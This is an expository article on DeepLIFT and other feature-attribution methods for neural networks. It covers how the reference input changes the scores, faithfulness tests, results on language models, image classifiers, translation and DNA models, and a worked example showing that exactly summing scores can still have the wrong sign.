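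A blurred copy keeps the photograph's colours and rough layout, so the scores mostly concern detail. The lightest blur also leaves a much smaller difference to explain than the mean-colour image does, because the blurred copies themselves get a logit 3.66 higher on average. Whatever the network can still recognise in the blurred copy contributes to the reference output and gets no score.

The reference also changes conclusions about how the network works. For the first 250 photographs, Kakati and Puhan calculated how much of the difference passed through VMamba's running memory. The share was 10% with the mean-colour reference, 30% with noise and 56% with blur.

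*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that, for a variant of integrated gradients, references of one constant colour performed much like the default of zero. On four of the six measures, their scores stayed within 0.7% of their group's average in one image classifier and within 4% in another. These average results need not contradict the ones above, because two maps can do equally well in a test while highlighting different pixels. Uniform noise, by contrast, reduced the overlap between the highlighted area and the object by 31% in the first classifier but gave the best overlap of any reference in the second. A reference that works well for one network may therefore work badly for another.

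Ordinary integrated gradients appears especially sensitive to the choice of reference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested it on 500 photographs using DiffID, a measure for which higher is better. The result was 0.16 with a zero image, 0.27 with a mean-colour image and 0.30 with a blurred copy. Kakati and Puhan found an even larger effect using a measure of how well the attribution scores predict changes in the logit as pixels are replaced, for which higher is also better.

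| Method | Mean colour | Blurred copy, 20 pixels | Four noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 2.11 | 2.52 |
| MambaLIFT, linear rule for convolutions | 2.05 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| MambaLIFT, final rule for convolutions | 3.75 | 3.74 | 4.10 |

The main experiments use the four noise images for this reason. Changing the rule for convolutions improved MambaLIFT more than any change of reference did, and it also made the results from different references more similar.

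Choosing a reference by its test results has a weakness, because the test also has to replace pixels with something, and that choice can favour one method over another. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, gradient×input and integrated gradients are among the methods with the best possible result when the test replaces pixels with zeros. When the test uses noise instead, other methods are best.

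The effect of the reference is harder to predict in a deep network. In Kakati and Puhan's test, the mean-colour reference came last for integrated gradients and for MambaLIFT with the linear rule, even though the test replaced pixels with the mean colour, which should have suited that reference.

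## What tests of the scores have found

DeepLIFT's scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, as long as the software handles every operation correctly. The method doesn't guarantee that an input's score also predicts what the network does when that input changes. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and they have to measure it.

The example network shows how the two can differ. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the Rescale scores are 1.5 for x1 and 3.5 for x2.

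| Inputs set to zero | New output | Actual drop from 9 | Drop according to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| x2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Summation-to-delta applies only to the last row. No pair of scores fits all three rows, because the first two require scores of 4 and 4, which sum to 8, while the last requires a sum of 5. The result of a faithfulness test therefore depends on how many inputs the test changes at once, and also on what it replaces them with.

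### The first experiments: digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues ran two experiments in their 2017 paper. For the first, they trained a convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which it did with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for instance, they subtracted each pixel's score for 3 from its score for 8 and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them (20% of the image). They measured how far this moved the log-odds from the original class towards the target class on 1,000 images.

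DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule changed the log-odds more than the other backward methods did. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, which suggests that saturation and thresholds, the two problems that motivated DeepLIFT, are uncommon in this network. DeepLIFT's lead probably came from RevealCancel's separate treatment of increases and decreases, since switching to Rescale made the results worse. The test also suits methods with a reference of zero, because an erased pixel looks like the black background, but this doesn't explain DeepLIFT's lead over integrated gradients and gradient×input, which benefit equally.

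The second experiment used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. Shrikumar and colleagues planted up to three copies of the binding motifs of two regulatory proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A motif is a short pattern of letters, with some variation, that a protein tends to bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned to detect GATA1, to detect TAL1, and to detect whether both were present.

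For each sequence, the DeepLIFT researchers found the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each stretch. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores on the TAL1 task and low scores on the GATA1 task, and stronger matches should score higher. On the task that requires both motifs, a motif should also score higher when the other one is present.

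- Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back, gave TAL1 credit on the GATA1 task. It also failed to show that the two motifs work together.
- Gradient×input scores jumped at a certain match strength and then barely increased, so weak matches could score as high as strong ones. In one sequence the letters CAGTTG, a chance near-match to TAL1's CAGATG, illustrated the problem.
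- Gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less on the task that requires both motifs.
- DeepLIFT with RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected those misses, and using Rescale on the convolutional layers kept the noise down.

Because the motifs were planted, the correct answer in this experiment is known, unlike with real DNA. However, that answer is based on how the sequences were made, so if the network learned something slightly different, a method that explained the network accurately would look wrong.

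### Removing several inputs at once

Ancona and colleagues turned the problem in the table above into a measure, Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it for a given n if, for every set S of n inputs,

Σ_{i in S} Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the inputs in S set to zero).

When n is the total number of inputs, the condition is summation-to-delta with a zero reference. When n is 1, occlusion satisfies it, because occlusion scores each input by the drop in output when that input is set to zero. In the example network, occlusion would give both inputs a score of 4, which is correct for removing either input alone, but the sum of the scores is wrong for removing both. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they compare can satisfy the condition for every n unless the network behaves linearly.

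They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each example, they drew 100 random sets of input features at each size, from a single feature to about 80% of them, and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the actual change in the output. They averaged this correlation over about a thousand examples per dataset. The networks classified digits, small colour photographs, larger photographs and film reviews.

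Occlusion was best for the smallest sets of inputs, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. DeepLIFT with Rescale closely followed integrated gradients, and both captured the joint effect of many inputs better than occlusion did. The exception was a recurrent network for film reviews, because the tested version of DeepLIFT had no rule for products. In a shallow network for the same reviews, all the methods gave similar results, with correlations close to 1 for almost every set size, because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

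The results were much worse for Inception V3, the deepest image classifier in the comparison. All the gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT, were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output, and their heatmaps were noisy. Most of the favourable evidence in this study comes from small networks.

### Whether the scores depend on the last layers

The last layers of a classifier decide between the classes, so an explanation that ignores them can't explain the decision. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested whether heatmaps depend on these layers by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. They used 200 images and three kinds of network, including the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Of the methods tested that modify the backpropagation rules, only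 DeepLIFT produced heatmaps that depended properly on the later layers. The methods that failed included guided backpropagation and the α-β rule of LRP with its usual settings.

The α-β rule fails because of its arithmetic. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule uses only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeated multiplication by such matrices brings different starting points closer together. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to one unit below and 1/3 to the other.

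| Layers passed | Relevance starting at (1, 0) | Relevance starting at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.556 and 0.444 | 0.444 and 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.502 and 0.498 | 0.498 and 0.502 |

Two classes that start from different units end up with almost the same heatmap. Sixt and colleagues show this on VGG-16, where the α-β rule gave nearly identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. The sums can still be exact, as in the table, where the relevance in every row adds up to 1.

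DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its linear rule uses negative weights as well as positive ones, so relevance can change sign as it passes through a layer. To confirm this explanation, Sixt and colleagues built a version of DeepLIFT in which the positive and negative parts could not mix, and its heatmaps converged.

Passing this check is a modest achievement. The plain gradient and the basic form of LRP don't converge either, and a heatmap that depends on every layer can still rank the pixels badly.

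In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure the stability of scores with a reliability index, 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the scores after a small disturbance, such as a little noise in the input. They offer it as a complement to tests of faithfulness. It could not replace those tests, because a method that gave every input the same scores would get a perfect 1.

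### Language models

More recent tests use larger networks and versions of DeepLIFT with rules for products and attention. Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on the language model Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. In their deletion test, they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps and recalculated the log-probability of the model's original response after each step. A good ranking makes the log-probability fall early, so the area under its curve is small.

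DeltaTrace had the smallest area on 10 of the 13 tasks, all except the three that require the model to look up several keys in a long text. Its largest improvement over FlashTrace, a method that repeatedly traces a response back to its sources, was on mathematics problems, where its area was 0.232 and FlashTrace's was 0.349.

The same study measured recall, the share of the relevant evidence that a method places among its highest-scoring tokens. For the lookup tasks, each method could select 10% of the tokens.

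| Keys to look up | Deletion area, DeltaTrace | Deletion area, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | Recall, FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 67% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 47% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.429 | 0.352 | 14% | 8% |

DeltaTrace is therefore worse by one measure and better by the other on the same examples. The results can differ because recall counts only the sentences that the task's designers marked as evidence, while deletion gives credit for any token that the response depends on. Recall also relies on the assumption that the model used the marked sentences.

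On variable tracking, in which the model follows a chain of assignments through a text, DeltaTrace had an average recall of 87.75%, compared with 79.41% for the next-best method, Information Flow Routes, and 76.57% for FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, a version of LRP for attention layers did slightly better, finding all the supporting facts in 87.5% of examples, compared with 85.4% for DeltaTrace.

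Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with FlashTrace on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. DeltaTrace had the smaller deletion area on 9 of the 13 tasks. The four tasks where it did worse again included all three lookup tasks, so this weakness is unlikely to be specific to one model.

The deletion test also favours DeltaTrace somewhat. The test replaces tokens with the end-of-sequence token, which DeltaTrace also uses as its reference, so the last step of the test produces the same prompt that DeltaTrace uses for comparison. DeltaTrace's lead might be smaller with a different replacement token.

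### Image classifiers

Kakati and Puhan reduced this kind of dependence by using noise images as MambaLIFT's references and replacing pixels with the mean colour in the main test. They replaced pixels in steps of 10%, once starting with the largest scores and once with the smallest, and measured the area between the two resulting logit curves. A larger area means the scores better separate the pixels that matter from those that don't. They tuned the methods on 1,000 photographs and tested them on another 1,000.

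| Method | Smaller VMamba | Larger VMamba |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, four noise images | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT, four noise images | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT came first on both models, with a statistically significant lead over MambaLRP. The lead shrank when the test replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the photograph. Kakati and Puhan had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.10 as negligible. By that standard, MambaLIFT was "non-inferior" on the smaller model, meaning no more than 0.10 worse than MambaLRP, and the two were equivalent on the larger model. MambaLIFT kept a clear lead over integrated gradients with either replacement.

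MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP depends on the reference. On the photographs used for tuning, MambaLRP's best result was 3.85. MambaLIFT reached 4.10 with noise images as the reference, but only 3.83 with the mean colour and 3.74 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

Both methods use a special LRP rule for convolutions, and this rule affected the results more than the choice of method did. Without it, MambaLRP scored 1.89, and MambaLIFT with noise images scored 2.79. MambaLIFT's sums are exact with or without the rule and with every reference, but its results on the tuning photographs ranged from 2.05 to 4.10. Exact sums are therefore a poor predictor of how well the scores will do in such a test.

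### Translation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by how much they help another network. They calculated how much each source word contributed to each word of the translation in a trained model, the teacher. They then trained a new model, the student, and fed these scores into its attention layers. If the scores capture how the source and the translation relate, the student should translate better.

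The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English when the student's attention scores were multiplied by the teacher's attribution scores in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Value zeroing blanks out one word's content in the attention layers and measures how much the other words' representations change.

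| Scores given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Gradient×input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |

DeepLIFT helped about as much as gradient×input, and much less than the methods that use attention. When the scores came from a larger teacher, mBART, DeepLIFT's effect on German ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, depending on how the student combined the scores with its own attention.

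This test measures the scores' usefulness more than their faithfulness. The student receives the scores through its attention layers, so scores that resemble attention have an advantage. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found support for this when they trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's scores. The better it could reproduce a method's scores, the more those scores helped the student.

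Nourbakhsh and colleagues also processed the scores in a way that removed much of what distinguishes DeepLIFT. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so DeepLIFT gives a list of contributions for each word. They reduced each list to the square root of the sum of its squared contributions, which is never negative. Contributions of 3 and −3 become about 4.2, although they sum to zero. The resulting scores no longer add up to the difference in output, and they can't show which words counted against a translation.

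### Resetting parts of the network

The strongest negative result concerns DeepLIFT's account of what happens inside a network. Kakati and Puhan tested the shares that MambaLIFT assigns to VMamba's internal mechanisms. They reset one mechanism in one block to its values from the reference run, left all other computations unchanged, and recorded how far the logit fell. They then calculated the rank correlation between these drops and the mechanisms' shares.

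| Mechanism reset to its reference values | Rank correlation between share and drop |
|---|---|
| Content written into the running memory | 0.29 |
| Content that bypasses the memory | 0.06 |
| Step size τ, B and C together | −0.09 |
| Running memory | −0.11 |
| The whole scanning branch | 0.24 |

These figures are for noise references, and the other references gave similarly weak results. The highest correlation for any mechanism was 0.39. For the running memory and the controls τ, B and C, larger shares went with slightly smaller drops.

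The memory's share of the logit difference is positive with all three types of reference, so resetting the memory in every block at once should lower the logit. With noise references, where the share is 30%, the reset raised the logit by 29% of the difference on average, and with the mean-colour reference it raised the logit by 25%. It lowered the logit only with the blurred reference, by 15%.

An input's share can have the wrong sign even when the shares sum exactly to the change in output. For example, if y = a·b, and a rises from 0 to 2 while b rises from −3 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. Under DeepLIFT's product rule, a's share is 2 × (−1) = −2 and b's share is 4 × 1 = 4. The shares sum to 2, which equals the change in output.

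| Factor | Share | Output after resetting it | Drop from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2 | 0 · 1 = 0 | 2 |
| b | 4 | 2 · (−3) = −6 | 8 |

The negative share implies that a lowered the output, yet resetting a also lowers it. The share averages the effect of a over b's two values, −3 and 1, while a reset measures it only at b's actual value of 1, where a raises the output. The two drops also sum to 10, five times the change in the output, because each reset removes the entire term that needs both factors to change.

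Conservation allows this because it only requires the shares of a and b to sum to 2. Neither share has to match the effect of a reset. VMamba has many such products, and later nonlinear layers can change the effect again. Resetting the whole scanning branch gave a result that differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of separate resets of its parts.

The discrepancy nearly disappears when the reference is very close to the input, because the two values of b are almost the same and the joint term is tiny. Kakati and Puhan confirmed this with the plain linear rule for convolutions, where shares and drops agreed to within 0.14%. In ordinary use, however, the reference is far from the input.

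A reset is also an imperfect standard, because it combines one mechanism's reference values with the actual values of all the others, and the network may never reach that state on a real image. Still, a user who reads "the memory contributed 30%" as a prediction of what would happen without the memory would get both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

### Use in genomics

DeepLIFT is still regularly used in the field it was made for. The review *Machine learning tools for deciphering the regulatory logic of enhancers* describes it as one of two state-of-the-art approaches for interpreting models of binding motifs. The other, TF-MoDISco, usually takes the output of a method like DeepLIFT and groups high-scoring stretches from many sequences into recurring patterns.

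Some networks in this field produce many outputs instead of a single number for DeepLIFT to explain. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* describes a network that predicts the footprints that proteins leave on DNA, at every position and at several sizes. To apply DeepLIFT, the study adds up the predicted footprint scores, either within a region a researcher picks or over the whole stretch of accessible DNA. This choice determines what the DeepLIFT scores explain, since a letter can matter for one footprint and not for the others.

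*Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction* uses DeepSHAP to explain predictions of gene activity. Its 32 references are sequences with no starting point for a gene, so their activity should be low. With these references, the scores are explanations of why a sequence is active compared with inactive DNA.

*Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* uses DeepLIFT, partly because it needed much less memory than SHAP, to find which genetic variants contributed most to a network's estimate of a person's disease risk. The study compares the scores with standard association tests, which measure how strongly each variant is linked to a disease. Agreement makes the network's behaviour more plausible, but it doesn't test whether the scores are faithful to the network. The network may rely on combinations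 of variants that a one-at-a-time test misses, in which case faithful scores would disagree with the association results.

Studies of binding motifs also can't calculate a recovery rate, because nobody has a complete list of the sites that the network relies on. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* compares stretches that have high DeepLIFT scores with JASPAR, a public database of known motifs. It keeps matches with a P value below 0.01 and discards motifs shorter than seven letters. A match suggests which protein the network has learned to detect, but with hundreds of motifs in a database, some stretches will match one by chance.

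For this reason, researchers still use planted motifs to measure accuracy, as Shrikumar and colleagues did in 2017. *BaGGLS*, which presents a statistical method for finding interactions between motifs in attribution scores, uses artificial 500-letter sequences containing real motifs. One pattern consists of two half-motifs that must appear in a set order and at a set distance. According to the study, this kind of direct evaluation would be impossible on real data.

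On real DNA, a researcher can still test whether the scores predict the network's behaviour by changing letters and running the network again. The MORC3 study used DeepLIFT/SHAP to analyse accessibility, but it ran such changes through a second network, Enformer. Running the same changes through the network that DeepLIFT explains would test its scores directly.
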